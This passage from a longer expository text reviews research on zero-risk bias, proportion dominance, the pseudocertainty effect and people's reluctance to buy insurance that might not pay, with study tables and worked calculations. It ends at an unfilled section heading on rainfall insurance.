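Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and experts on hazardous waste policy showed it least. Baron and colleagues attributed this to training, since many of the experts had also studied economics or statistics. Most people did not return the questionnaire, so the percentages don't reliably show what each profession thinks.

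| Group | Posted | Returned | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired and semi-retired judges | 200 | 89 | 44.5% |
| Environmentalists | 269 | 94 | 34.9% |
| Experts on hazardous waste policy | 100 | 29 | 29.0% |
| Economists | 200 | 57 | 28.5% |
| Heads of oil and chemical companies | 418 | 60 | 14.4% |
| Legislators | 1,170 | 104 | 8.9% |

Legislators who fill in a long form about landfills probably care more about landfills than those who don't, and some legislators left the form to a staff member.

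Concerns about fairness may have kept some respondents from choosing to eliminate the risk in one city, even if that option appealed to them. Residents of both cities start with the same yearly risk, 4 in a million. Halving the cases leaves everyone with a risk of 2 in a million, while complete cleanup in the equal version leaves people in the larger city with 3 in a million and people in the smaller city with none. A respondent could like the idea of a risk-free city and still think this difference unfair.

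Other answers in the same questionnaire suggest that many respondents were not trying to prevent as much illness as possible. Baron and colleagues described a company that had dumped waste where it could harm nobody, and a dangerous site that a bankrupt firm had left on the edge of a growing town. Cleaning up either would cost the same. Of the respondents, 51% would rather make the company clean up its own harmless waste than the dangerous site. More people therefore passed up the best outcome to make a polluter clean up its own waste than to get a complete cleanup.

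### One large reduction or two small ones

In the experiments by Ritov and colleagues, people chose between a large cut in one risk and smaller cuts in two that gave the same overall reduction. Suppose a household faces two dangers, each with a risk of 6 in 10,000. One measure lowers the first risk to 2 in 10,000 and leaves the second at 6, while another lowers both to 4. A salesman could describe the measures by how much they improve on the present situation (4 off one risk, or 2 off each) or by how far they fall short of zero risk (2 and 6, or 4 and 4).

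More people were indifferent between the options when the researchers compared them with a no-risk ideal. This comparison may make it easier to see that the household's total risk is the same either way. When the researchers described the options as improvements on the present situation, people preferred to reduce both risks unless they could eliminate one.

Diminishing sensitivity can explain the preference for reducing both risks. If the value of a reduction equals the square root of its size, reducing one risk by 4 is worth 2 units, while reducing two risks by 2 each is worth about 2.8 units in total. Diminishing sensitivity also fits a related experiment, in which people were less willing to buy a product at any price if it slightly increased two risks than if it increased one risk by a comparable larger amount.

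It cannot explain the exception at zero. On the square-root rule, taking all 6 off one risk is worth 2.4 units and taking 3 off each is worth 3.5 in total, so people should still prefer to cut both. Eliminating one risk would have no special appeal to Ben, the resident who judges projects by percentages, because he would see 100% off one risk as equal to 50% off each of two. If the risks start out equal, as they do here, a preference for eliminating one has to come from something about zero itself.

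When people judged one change at a time, they again placed an especially high value on eliminating a risk, and an even higher value if another risk would also disappear. The shoppers, however, had offered nothing extra for a completely safe product.

Ritov and colleagues also found that people valued removing a risk less if its source remained. For example, a town might make its water safe by closing a polluted well or by fitting a filter that catches all the poison. If residents pay less for the filter, they may want to be rid of the pollution itself, or they may doubt that the filter will always work. The second reason is sensible, and it makes surveys that ask people to imagine a risk of exactly zero harder to interpret, because respondents may not believe the risk is zero.

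The landfill question doesn't separate the wish to prevent cancers from the wish to remove waste, because complete cleanup does both. Some people want waste gone for its own sake. In Baron and colleagues' study, 17% of respondents said the company should clean up a remote site regardless of the cost, even though the waste there was "completely harmless to people", though some of them may have been thinking of animals.

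### Urns and patients

Estimates of how many people show zero-risk bias vary widely. Schneider, Streicher and colleagues (2017) tried to find out why in *Measuring the Zero-Risk Bias*. In four studies, they compared questionnaires with tasks that required people to act, and forced choices with tasks that let people divide resources freely. They also varied what was at stake. The bias appeared with every method, but how often depended heavily on the setting.

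People showed zero-risk bias more in abstract tasks than in concrete ones. They also seemed to think it appropriate to remove all the risk from one lottery urn and leave it in another, but not to treat people this way in a health scenario, where fairness influenced their choices.

The difference makes sense. Suppose a player will draw once from each of two urns, each containing 6 losing balls, and has enough money to remove 6 balls. She can remove all the losing balls from one urn without wronging anybody, because both draws are hers. But if two patients each risk a dangerous complication, eliminating one patient's risk leaves the other's unchanged, and he could fairly ask why. The landfill question is more like the patients' case, which may be one reason so few respondents ranked complete cleanup first.

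Schneider and colleagues also found that people who chose zero risk in one task were no more likely to choose it in another. If some people had a stronger preference for zero risk than others, their choices should have correlated at least slightly across tasks. The lack of correlation is only limited evidence against such a preference, because a single choice is a noisy measure and noise pushes correlations towards zero. But it does make it hard to describe particular people as having zero-risk bias, or to predict from a gambling task how a health official will spend a budget.

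### Lives saved as a share of those at risk

People may choose complete cleanup even if they place no special value on reaching zero. Suppose Ben scores each landfill plan by adding the percentage of cases it prevents in the larger city to the percentage it prevents in the smaller one. Halving the cases in both cities scores 100. Concentrating on the larger city scores 62.5 + 25, or 87.5. Complete cleanup scores 25 + 100 = 125 when it prevents 6 cases, and 12.5 + 100 = 112.5 when it prevents 5. Ben ranks it first in both versions, and would for the same reason if it left a few cases in the smaller city.

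To test whether people think in proportions, researchers have to offer choices in which no risk falls to zero. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 162 students to judge the benefit of sending a plane with water purification equipment to Rwandan refugees, who were dying of diseases carried by dirty water. The equipment would keep about 1,500 people alive. The share of clean water needs being met would rise by 45 percentage points in a camp of 11,000 and by 2 in a camp of 250,000.

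The students rated the benefit at 6.5 on average for the small camp and 4.5 for the large one, on a scale from 0 to 8. They would send the plane to the small camp 93% of the time and to the large one 59% of the time. These figures exclude students who believed the plane would save substantially more people in the small camp.

The experiment also varied how much of the need other countries had already met, so the plane arrived either near the beginning of the effort or near the end, when it brought the total to 95%. Students rated the plane about half a point more beneficial near the end, but were no more likely to send it. The share of the problem that the plane solved therefore affected their ratings about four times as much as how close it brought the camp to a complete solution. Even the best-supplied camp still had 5% of its need unmet, so the students never judged a plane that completed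 the effort.

Comparing options side by side makes people pay less attention to the share of a problem each one solves. In another experiment, 165 students imagined running a charity and said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. They answered on separate pages for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About two thirds set a higher minimum for the diseases that killed more people, and the median minimum in this group rose from 9,000 lives for the smallest disease to 100,000 for the largest. The same students then ranked three treatments after being shown how many lives each would save.

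| Deaths a year without treatment | Lives saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 160,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 290,000 | 20,000 | 7% |

About 60% now ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only 16% ranked them by the share. The landfill question also presented its plans side by side, which should have encouraged people to count cases. A council that considers one hazard at each meeting doesn't have a side-by-side comparison to encourage this.

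Proportions still had some influence when people compared options directly. In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) asked 44 students about an anthrax attack on two cities, with enough antibiotic to save either 225 of the 300 people at risk in one city or 230 of the 920 at risk in the other. Across this and similar scenarios, 48% of the answers favoured saving the larger share. Neither option came close to saving everyone, so a preference for certainty cannot explain these answers.

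Even a small weight on proportions can produce this result. Suppose a student gives one point for each life saved and a tenth of a point for each percentage point of the population saved. The smaller city then scores 225 + 7.5 and the larger one 230 + 2.5, so they tie. If she gave the percentage any more weight, she would choose the smaller city and save five fewer people, but with a weight this small she would never give up fifty lives for the same difference in percentages. In the landfill question, complete cleanup meant giving up one prevented case in six, a much larger share than 5 lives in 230.

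### Mistaking a share for a number

Some people who choose the larger share may not realise what they are giving up. Baron (1997), in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, found that people would pay less for government medical insurance when more patients could not be cured, even though the number who could be cured stayed the same. In another experiment, he asked people how much of a government windfall they would spend on reducing various risks. Their answers did not depend on whether he described the reductions as percentages or as numbers of lives, although they knew that some of the risks were much more common than others.

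The number of deaths each disease causes should have made a difference, because preventing 10% of the deaths from a disease that kills 50,000 people saves 5,000 people, while preventing 10% of the deaths from one that kills 50 saves five. Baron suggested that people generally confuse proportions with differences, so cutting deaths by a tenth and cutting them by a given number seem like the same kind of claim.

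The confusion can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Bartels cites Milwaukee, where many people fell ill in 1993 because the water contained the parasite Cryptosporidium. The treatment plants removed about 99% of the parasite, and the city set aside $89 million for improvements that included raising this to 99.999%. The upgrade would reduce the parasites that get through, which are the ones that make people ill, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Bartels, however, treats it as a small absolute gain made attractive by the prospect of a complete solution. Judging whether it was worth $89 million requires knowing how many people the remaining 1% would have made ill, which the percentages don't show.

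People drop the preference for larger shares to some extent when they think harder, as we would expect if it were a mistake. Most of Bartels's participants agreed on reflection that the number of lives should determine the choice. Participants who described themselves as analytical rather than intuitive thinkers were also less drawn to the larger share when they saw both options together.

Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, tested this with 100 psychology students. In one scenario, two houses were on fire, and the students could save all 10 people in the small one or some of the 100 people in the big one. When they could also save 10 people from the big house, students chose the larger share in 62% of the scenarios. When they could save 11, they did so in 35%. Students who gave up the extra life tended to answer faster.

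The students who sacrificed a life for a larger share were also worse at a game in which they tried to draw a red ball from one of two trays. A tray with 1 red ball in 10 gives a better chance than a tray with 9 in 100, but the larger number of red balls is tempting. Someone who habitually thinks in proportions should do well at this game, so Mata concluded that these students had failed to think carefully, rather than that they preferred proportions in general. Earlier findings were mixed on whether skill with numbers protects people from the error, and in one study people with better skills were more prone to it.

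### The appeal of 100%

Li's vaccine experiments help to separate the appeal of certainty from the appeal of the number 100%. Both vaccines in the experiment described earlier had "100%" in their descriptions, so a fondness for the number should have made both attractive, yet people preferred the one that was sure to work on the viruses it covered. If they had added percentages, they would have chosen the other vaccine, which prevents 70% of the cases caused by each virus, rather than all cases of some and none of the rest. This result therefore points to apparent certainty as the reason for their preference.

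In a further experiment with 129 people, Li added vaccines described without the figure "100%", such as one that is 80% effective against viruses that cause 87.5% of cases, which also prevents 70% of cases overall. People liked these less than either of the other vaccines, including the one that was 70% effective against every virus, which offers nobody certain protection against anything. So the number 100 has some appeal apart from certainty. Li also points out that almost anything can be described as 100% of something.

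Researchers have since found a similar preference where there is no danger to remove. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a general tendency to overvalue perfect scores and ratings, even when the difference from a near-perfect one may be negligible. Some of the appeal of "zero risk" may come from this tendency rather than from fear, since a product that is 100% safe also has a perfect score.

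None of Li's choices required anyone to accept more cancer, and none of Bartels's anthrax options saved everyone. To test whether people will sacrifice lives to eliminate a risk entirely, an experimenter could keep Bartels's choice between saving 225 of 300 people and 230 of 920, and ask other people to choose between saving 225 of 225 and 230 of 460. In both choices, the option that saves five fewer people saves a share of its city that is 50 percentage points larger, but only in the second choice can everyone in one city survive. If more people gave up the five lives in the second choice, the larger share could not explain the difference. Mata's burning houses come close to this test, but the option for the small house always saved everyone in it, so the students never chose between saving most of a small group and saving slightly more people from a large one.

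## Certainty created by the way a risk is described

Mata's students saw saving everyone in the small house as a complete rescue only because the scenario presented the two burning houses as separate problems. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used the term "pseudocertainty effect" for the appeal of apparent certainty that holds only within one stage or one category of a problem that is uncertain as a whole.

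### The two-stage game

Tversky and Kahneman asked three groups of students to choose between $30 and a chance of $45. One in ten would play for real money by drawing a ball from a bag.

The first group chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. The second group considered a two-stage game, which had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize and a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, which offered the first group's choice. Players had to choose before the game began. The third group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45.

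| Version | Overall chance of $30 | Overall chance of $45 | Respondents | Chose the $30 option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $30 | 100% | 80% | 77 | 78% |
| Two stages | 25% | 20% | 85 | 74% |
| Same odds in one step | 25% | 20% | 81 | 42% |

The two-stage and one-step versions are the same gamble. A player who picks the $30 in the two-stage game gets it only if she reaches the second stage, so her chance is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. If she picks the $45, her chance is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. Yet students answered the two-stage version almost exactly as they answered the version with a sure $30.

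Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people ignore the first stage because, if the game ends there, they win nothing whichever option they picked. People then compare only the second-stage options, where the $30 looks certain. Tversky and Kahneman expected this to happen when some event leads to the same outcome under every option, and the problem states the other probabilities as they would be if that event did not happen. The one-step version gives the odds for the whole game, so it doesn't prompt people to ignore part of it.

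Another 205 people answered all three versions without any payment. Of these, 54% chose the $30 option when it was certain, 55% chose it in the two-stage game and 24% chose it in the one-step version. Between the last two versions, 83 people switched from $30 to $45 and only 21 switched the other way. Those versions describe the same gamble, so careless answers should produce about as many switches in each direction, which makes carelessness a poor explanation for the difference.

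Regret is a more plausible explanation. Someone who reaches the second stage, tries for the $45 and loses knows she could have had $30. A player who loses in the one-step version may never find out what the other option would have paid. In a later paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman reported that the effect was just as strong when they linked the chance events so that every problem gave the same opportunity for regret.

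The same mental step could explain why Conlisk's respondents showed the usual Allais reversal much less often when he described the gambles in stages. If people ignore the stage that both options share, they compare the same two things each time and have no reason to change their answer.

### Epidemics, tumours and vaccines

Tversky and Kahneman also tested the idea with questions about loss of life. Most people thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, but preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 to an 8% chance of losing 100. In another version, there was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and lives were at risk only if it did. In that case, one programme would lead to a sure loss of 75 lives and the other to an 80% chance of losing 100.

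The overall odds were therefore 10% and 8%, but people answered as if the 75 deaths were certain. They preferred a programme that would lead to 8 deaths on average over one that would lead to 7.5. Pseudocertainty made the safer programme less attractive here because the outcome that looked certain was a loss.

Seventy-two physicians gave similar answers when Tversky and Kahneman put three cases to them at a meeting of the California Medical Association. Each case involved treating a 40-year-old man with a tumour. Radical treatment might kill him at once but would give him 30 more years if he survived, and moderate treatment would give him 18.

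| Case | Radical treatment: chance of 30 years | Moderate treatment: chance of 18 years | Chose moderate treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable tumour | 80% | 100% | 65% |
| 25% chance that the tumour is treatable | 80% if treatable | 100% if treatable | 68% |
| Same overall odds in one step | 20% | 25% | 32% |

The last two cases again have identical odds. In both, radical treatment would leave 20 of 100 such patients alive for 30 years each, and moderate treatment would leave 25 alive for 18 years each. At least 36% of the physicians must have chosen moderate treatment under one description and radical treatment under the other. A group of 180 students answered similarly.

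In the best-known test with a protective measure, a vaccine study from 1982, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein gave college students one of two questionnaires (*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, 1985). In one, a disease would strike 20% of the population and a vaccine would protect half of the people who took it. In the other, the disease had two strains, each likely to strike 10% of the population, and nobody would get both. The vaccine gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other.

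Both vaccines cut a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but 57% of students said they would get the one that was fully effective against one strain, compared with 40% for the one that protected half of its users. Slovic and colleagues give these percentages without the number of students, and with fewer than about 65 students per questionnaire, a gap this size would be hard to distinguish from chance.

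The students seem to have responded to the zero beside one of the strains. Thinking in proportions doesn't explain the gap, because Ben would again be indifferent between the two vaccines.

### Where one risk ends and another begins

The vaccine could reduce a risk to zero because the questionnaire counted each strain as a separate risk. People can often divide a hazard in more than one way, as with the two approaches to the town's junction.

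Suppose a traveller has a 10% chance of catching an infection from the water during a ten-day trip. She has a 2% chance of catching each of five infections and cannot catch more than one. A vaccine would fully protect her against one of them. Alternatively, she could buy purifying tablets that make the water completely safe for two days. If the danger is the same every day, either measure reduces her overall risk from 10% to 8%.

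| How she groups the risk | Vaccine | Tablets |
|---|---|---|
| By infection | Complete protection from one, none from the other four | 20% reduction for each infection |
| By day | 20% reduction on each day | Complete protection on two days, none on the other eight |
| All infections over the whole trip | 20% reduction | 20% reduction |

A clinic selling the vaccine would benefit from describing the risk by infection, and a shop selling the tablets from describing it by day. Under the probability weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses in 1992, cutting a risk from 2% to zero removes 0.062 of decision weight, while cutting it from 10% to 8% removes only 0.021. This suggests that the traveller would value the vaccine about three times as much if she thought about one infection on its own.

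Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of insurance that covers fire but not flood, which an agent can present either as full protection against fire or as a reduction in the overall chance of losing property. They predicted that the first description would sell better. They also suggested that people buy insurance partly to stop worrying, so how the agent describes the covered risks can change how much relief the policy brings.

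Dividing a risk into small pieces can also make people neglect it. According to Slovic and colleagues, an American motorist at the time faced one fatal accident in about 3.5 million trips and one disabling injury in about 100,000. With odds that low, a motorist has little reason to buckle up for any single trip. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed rises to 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury to 33%. In laboratory experiments, people led to consider a lifetime of driving were more favourable to seat belts and air bags than people who considered one trip at a time.

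Describing the risk of driving over many trips helped because the risk of a single trip already looked like zero. It did not make the seat belt seem to eliminate a risk, since a seat belt leaves some danger under either description. Someone who wants to promote protection may therefore need to describe the risk narrowly for a vaccine that eliminates one disease and broadly for a seat belt.

Changing the boundary of a described risk sometimes changes the benefit too. In *Framing Effects on Willingness and Perceptions towards COVID-19 Vaccination among University Students*, researchers expected Italian students to be more willing to get vaccinated if they read that the vaccines were 100% effective at preventing hospitalisation than if they read how well the vaccines prevented infection. But avoiding hospitalisation and avoiding infection are different benefits, so a student who preferred the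 first description might just care more about serious illness. A clean test of pseudocertainty has to keep the overall benefit the same, as the two-strain questionnaire did.

### Attempts to weaken the effect

In Li's experiments, which extended the vaccine study to viruses that cause cancer, people still preferred full effectiveness against some of the targets when the description placed the vaccine within a broader range of targets. Reminding them of the wider problem therefore did not remove the effect, though it might have if the effect depends on where people draw the boundary.

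The conference poster *Numeracy, Pseudocertainty, and the 100% Effect* (Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues, 2019) reports three vaccine studies, with 227 students, 435 online workers and 285 students. The second and third tried to help people with the arithmetic. In the second, telling some participants that the vaccine's overall effectiveness against all strains was 70% reduced the effect, mainly among people who were good with numbers. In the third, showing some participants a pictograph, a chart that shows a proportion with symbols, reduced the effect whether or not they were good with numbers.

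These results suggest that the preference arises partly because people don't work out the overall protection. They also raise doubts about Li's finding that the number 100 is appealing in itself. Silverstein and colleagues compared vaccines described with "100%", either as the effectiveness or as the share of viruses covered (such as "70% effective against 100% of the viruses"), with vaccines described without it, and found no separate effect of the number. They found mixed evidence on whether skill with numbers protects people from pseudocertainty.

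The size of the effect also seems to depend on the odds. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment on reduction of compound lotteries, the principle that people should treat a multi-stage gamble exactly like a one-stage gamble with the same final odds. The level of the probabilities played an important part in how people violated this principle. The 32-point gap that Tversky and Kahneman found with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to a one-in-a-thousand flood risk.

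### Whether the stages carry information

The independence axiom requires a player to ignore the first stage, so one who prefers a sure $30 should also pick the $30 in the two-stage game. Her choices conflict only if she then takes the 20% chance of $45 in the one-step version. The conflict doesn't show which choice she should change. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged this, and added that it is hard to say whether people overvalue eliminating a risk or undervalue reducing it.

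Someone who rejects the independence axiom can defend the certainty effect by pointing out that a sure $30 and a 25% chance of $30 are different prospects. That defense does not work for pseudocertainty, because the two-stage and one-step versions have identical final odds. Tversky and Kahneman regarded pseudocertainty as the more basic inconsistency because a preference should not depend on how the problem is described.

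However, a two-stage choice can differ from a single-stage one in more than its description. A player in the two-stage game may learn early that she is out, which makes no practical difference when the game lasts a few minutes. But a patient who learns early that his tumour is untreatable can avoid a useless operation and plan his last weeks. If a doctor can test the tumour before choosing a treatment, and it is treatable, she chooses between a certain 18 years and an 80% chance of 30, so the description in stages is accurate. If she has to choose before anyone can know, she chooses between a 25% chance of 18 years and a 20% chance of 30.

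People seem to respond to timing itself. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested principles of choice over time with real money. They found violations of timing independence, the principle that people should not care whether they commit to a plan at the start or decide as events unfold, if everything else is the same. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* describes another experiment, with three equivalent decisions, that also gave evidence against the principle. So some of the difference between one-step and staged problems may arise because people care about when things are settled. This concern can't explain the vaccine study, because neither questionnaire gave students any news before they decided.

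Describing a risk by its causes can also show what remains to be done. If a vaccine stops one of two strains, a health official knows that a vaccine against the other would reduce the remaining risk from 10% to zero. If the first vaccine instead fails half the time at random, a second one like it would leave a risk of 5%, provided the two fail independently. Preferring a measure that eliminates one cause of a risk may therefore be a sensible habit when more measures are on the way, although the students had no second vaccine to consider.

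Naming the risks a contract covers also makes responsibility easier to assign. If an insurer promises to cover every fire, a homeowner can tell after one fire whether it has kept its promise. If it promised only to lower her overall chance of an uninsured loss by 20%, no single loss could show that it had broken the promise. This is a good reason to want contracts that name the risks they cover, although a policy that covers only fire leaves her just as exposed to floods.

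## Insurance that might not pay

Kahneman and Tversky introduced probabilistic insurance, which carries a known chance that the insurer will not pay a valid claim. In their 1979 paper, they asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that full cover against fire or theft seemed barely worth its price. The insurer then offered a scheme in which the customer paid half the premium at the start. If a loss occurred on an odd day of the month, she would pay the other half and the insurer would cover the whole loss. If it occurred on an even day, the insurer would refund her payment and she would bear the loss herself. Eighty percent of the students said they would not buy this insurance.

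### Why a cautious person should accept

Under expected utility, anyone who dislikes risk and is indifferent between full cover and no cover should take the scheme. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two she gets. Since she finds them equally good, the toss is as good as either. Compare it with probabilistic insurance:

| | Coin toss between full cover and none | Probabilistic insurance |
|---|---|---|
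| No loss occurs | Even chance of paying the full premium or nothing | Pays half the premium for certain |
| A loss occurs | Even chance of full cover for the full premium, or no cover and no premium | The same |

The only difference is in the first row, where probabilistic insurance replaces a gamble over the premium with the gamble's average. A person who dislikes risk prefers the average to the gamble.

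Let w be her wealth, y the full premium, L the loss and p its probability. Let her utility be 1 if she keeps all her wealth and 0 if she bears the loss.

1. She is indifferent between full cover and none, so u(w − y) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.
2. Probabilistic insurance is worth (1 − p) u(w − y/2) + (p/2)(1 − p) + (p/2) × 0, which equals (1 − p)[u(w − y/2) + p/2].
3. Because she dislikes risk, losing y/2 for certain is at least as good as an even chance of losing y or nothing. So u(w − y/2) is at least ½ × 1 + ½(1 − p) = 1 − p/2.
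4. Putting this into step 2, probabilistic insurance is worth at least (1 − p)(1 − p/2 + p/2) = 1 − p, the value of full cover.

The advantage is tiny, though. Someone with $600,000 and logarithmic utility would pay at most about $700 a year to insure a $125,000 house against a 1 in 200 risk of fire. For that person, the scheme is better than full cover by about ten cents a year. A student who found it complicated, or who expected trouble over the refund, had reason enough to say no. The question therefore shows that most people prefer the option that expected utility ranks lower, but not how strongly they prefer it.

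### Locks, alarms and ordinary policies

Much of what people buy for protection is also probabilistic. A smoke alarm can have a flat battery and a burglar can force a lock, so these products lower the chance of a loss without removing it. People buy them partly because they cost little compared with the losses they prevent. If a $60 lock prevents $300 of theft on average, a buyer who values it at only half that amount will still pay for it. Kahneman and Tversky's students had no such margin, because they were told that even full cover was barely worth the price.

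No shop sells a lock that nobody can force, so buyers also can't compare an ordinary lock with a perfect one, whereas the students could compare the cheaper scheme with a policy that always paid. The packaging also doesn't give the lock's chance of failure.

Ordinary insurance may also fail to pay. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, point out that nearly every policy has exclusions, such as war, and that any insurer may go bankrupt. Advertisements seldom mention this, so customers experience a form of pseudocertainty. They think of the policy as complete protection until someone tells them the chance that it will fail.

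### The price of a 1% chance of non-payment

A bankrupt insurer can't refund premiums, so Wakker and colleagues dropped the refund. They also asked for prices, to measure how much people dislike the risk. Stanford students imagined owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of fire each year, and stated the most they would pay for full cover. The students then priced a policy that was identical except for a 1% chance that the insurer would reject a claim. After a fire, the company would draw a two-digit number at random and pay nothing if it matched the last two digits of the customer's Social Security number.

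The researchers repeated the question for a more expensive house. They also put similar questions to two other groups, who were told the price of the standard policy and asked how much less they would pay for the unreliable one.

| Respondents | Insurance | Standard policy | With a 1% chance of non-payment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 Stanford students | $125,000 house | $700 | $500 | 29% |
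| The same students | $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 | 31% |
| 144 university students | Car | $100 | $70 | 30% |
| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 | 25% |

The answers for the cheaper house imply a large certainty premium. Without insurance, the student faces a 100 in 20,000 chance of bearing the cost of a fire. The unreliable policy lowers this to 1 in 20,000, and full cover lowers it to zero. The median student would pay $500 for the unreliable policy, or about $5 for each 1 in 20,000 reduction in risk, and another $200 to remove the last 1 in 20,000.

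Under expected utility, a 1% chance of non-payment should lower the price by about 1%. Let D be the number of dollars, at their everyday value to her, that would hurt as much to lose as an uninsured fire. If the chance of fire is p, full cover is worth roughly

y ≈ pD

If the insurer fails to pay a fraction r of claims, a risk worth prD remains. The unreliable policy is therefore worth

x ≈ pD − prD = (1 − r)y

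A more cautious person has a larger D, but that raises both prices in the same proportion. With logarithmic utility, someone who would pay $700 for full cover should pay about $693 for the unreliable policy. Wakker and colleagues tried twenty utility functions, including some in which a dollar is worth 1,000 times as much after an uninsured loss as before it, and the price never fell by more than 1.4%.

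People tolerate a small certain shortfall much better than a small risk of no payment. When 57 business students in Chicago priced a policy that always paid 99% of a claim, the median offer was 95% of their price for full cover. For a policy with a 1% chance of paying nothing, the median offer was 50%. Both policies pay 99% of losses on average, so the students were reacting to the chance of getting nothing.

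### How much probability weighting explains

If people overweight small probabilities, a 1 in 20,000 chance of an unpaid fire can worry them a great deal. Prelec's function, with the same setting as before, gives it 23% as much weight as the 1 in 200 chance of a fire, although it is only 1% as likely. The unreliable policy then removes 77% of the weight, so someone who would pay $700 for full cover would offer $541 for this policy.

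That accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the $693 that expected utility implies and the $500 that students offered. But the result depends on the function used and on how people combine the two chances.

| Assumption | Price of the unreliable policy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | $693 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 function, chances multiplied | $670 |
| Prelec's function, each stage weighted separately | $653 |
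| Prelec's function, chances multiplied | $541 |
| Median answer | $500 |

Wakker and colleagues chose Prelec's function because it has the right shape at very small probabilities, where the 1992 function was never meant to apply. They also had to assume that people multiply the chance of a fire by the chance of non-payment before weighting the result. But in the two-stage game described earlier, students seemed to look only at the second stage. If people did that here, they would see a 1% risk, give it a weight of about 7% and ask for a discount of about $47. Of these accounts, weighting explains the survey best, but it requires people to treat two-stage problems differently from one question to the next.

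### Experiments with money at stake

The offers in these surveys were hypothetical. *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance and implications for an insurer's solvency level* (Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues, 2014) tested such offers with a large real payment. The researchers told 181 people in Germany that they had inherited a coin collection worth €800, with a 5% risk of theft. At the end, a random draw would make one person's collection real. Participants stated the most they would pay for each of four policies, which differed only in the chance that the insurer would default. A sealed envelope held the actual price, and a participant bought the policy at that price if she had offered at least as much, so her best strategy was to bid her true value.

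| Chance of non-payment | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median offer | €54 | €49 | €40 | €29 |
| Average offer | €92 | €69 | €57 | €46 |

These figures leave out 13 people who would not pay for any policy. Expected utility implies that the median should fall only to about €52 at a 3% risk of non-payment, so people reacted far too strongly to that risk. It is less clear whether they gave extra weight to certainty. The average offer fell by €23 for the first percentage point of risk, then by €12 and €11. The median fell by €5, €9 and €11, so the typical participant minded the third percentage point more than the first. The large first drop in the average came mainly from high bidders. The offer that only a tenth of participants exceeded fell from €222 to €150.

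Of the 168 participants who wanted insurance, only 6 would accept only the fully reliable policy, and 129 would pay something for all four. But Zimmer and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Zimmer, Schade and Gründl in 2009, a considerable number of people refused any policy that might default.

The design may have exaggerated the differences between policies. All four appeared on one screen, in the same order for everyone, and the description of the default risk ended with an exclamation mark. Each person's answers also had only a 1 in 181 chance of affecting anyone's money.

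Herrero, Tomás and Villar (2006), in *Decision theories and probabilistic insurance*, tested Kahneman and Tversky's original scheme against both full cover and no cover. Their results fit the prediction that risk-averse people who are indifferent between full cover and no cover will prefer full cover to the scheme, and the scheme to no cover. The first preference contradicts expected utility and the second contradicts prospect theory. The two preferences are also inconsistent with the indifference, since anyone who holds both should prefer full cover to no cover. Regret theory can accommodate this because it lets the value of an option depend on what it is compared with, but it failed Tversky and Kahneman's tests with money managers and football bets.

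### When the chance of non-payment is unknown

Customers rarely know how likely an insurer is to default. Lambregts, van Bruggen and Bleichrodt (2021), in *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*, studied how this affects demand in an experiment with 117 students in Rotterdam. Each student received €25 and could lose some of it. In one choice, students could accept a 10% chance of losing €17.50 or pay €1.40 for insurance that had a 20% chance of not paying a claim. Draws from bags of ten tokens determined the outcomes. Students could see the mix of token colours for known risks, but for unknown risks the tokens carried letters in undisclosed proportions.

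The researchers compared all four combinations of known and unknown risks of loss and non-payment, with nine choices for each. Students bought insurance less often when the chance of non-payment was unknown. The difference was about 5 percentage points when the risk of loss was known. Making the risk of loss unknown had no clear effect overall.

Students who avoided unknown odds in separate gambles were no more put off than other students by an unknown chance of non-payment. Their choices therefore did not support the obvious explanation, a dislike of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Lambregts and colleagues suggest that their measure of this dislike was too crude, because most students avoided ambiguity when a loss was unlikely and sought it when a loss was likely.

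The results also fit poorly with probability weighting. If people overweight small chances of loss and underweight large ones, they should be keenest to insure against unlikely losses. The students instead bought more insurance as losses became more likely, even those whose other choices showed the usual weighting pattern. But these risks ranged from 10% to 90%, and the smallest chance of non-payment was ten times the one in the Stanford survey. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unreliable protection in general than about removing the last small chance of non-payment.

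Biener, Landmann and Santana found larger effects in a big behavioural experiment, reported in *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*. Introducing a risk of non-payment reduced demand by 17.1 percentage points, and introducing uncertainty about that risk reduced it by 14.5. People who disliked risk and ambiguity reacted most. An earlier version, *Contract Nonperformance and Ambiguity in Insurance Markets* (Landmann, Biener and colleagues, 2015), describes a field experiment in a low-income setting, where weak regulation can make unpaid claims a serious concern.

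### Rainfall insurance for farmers

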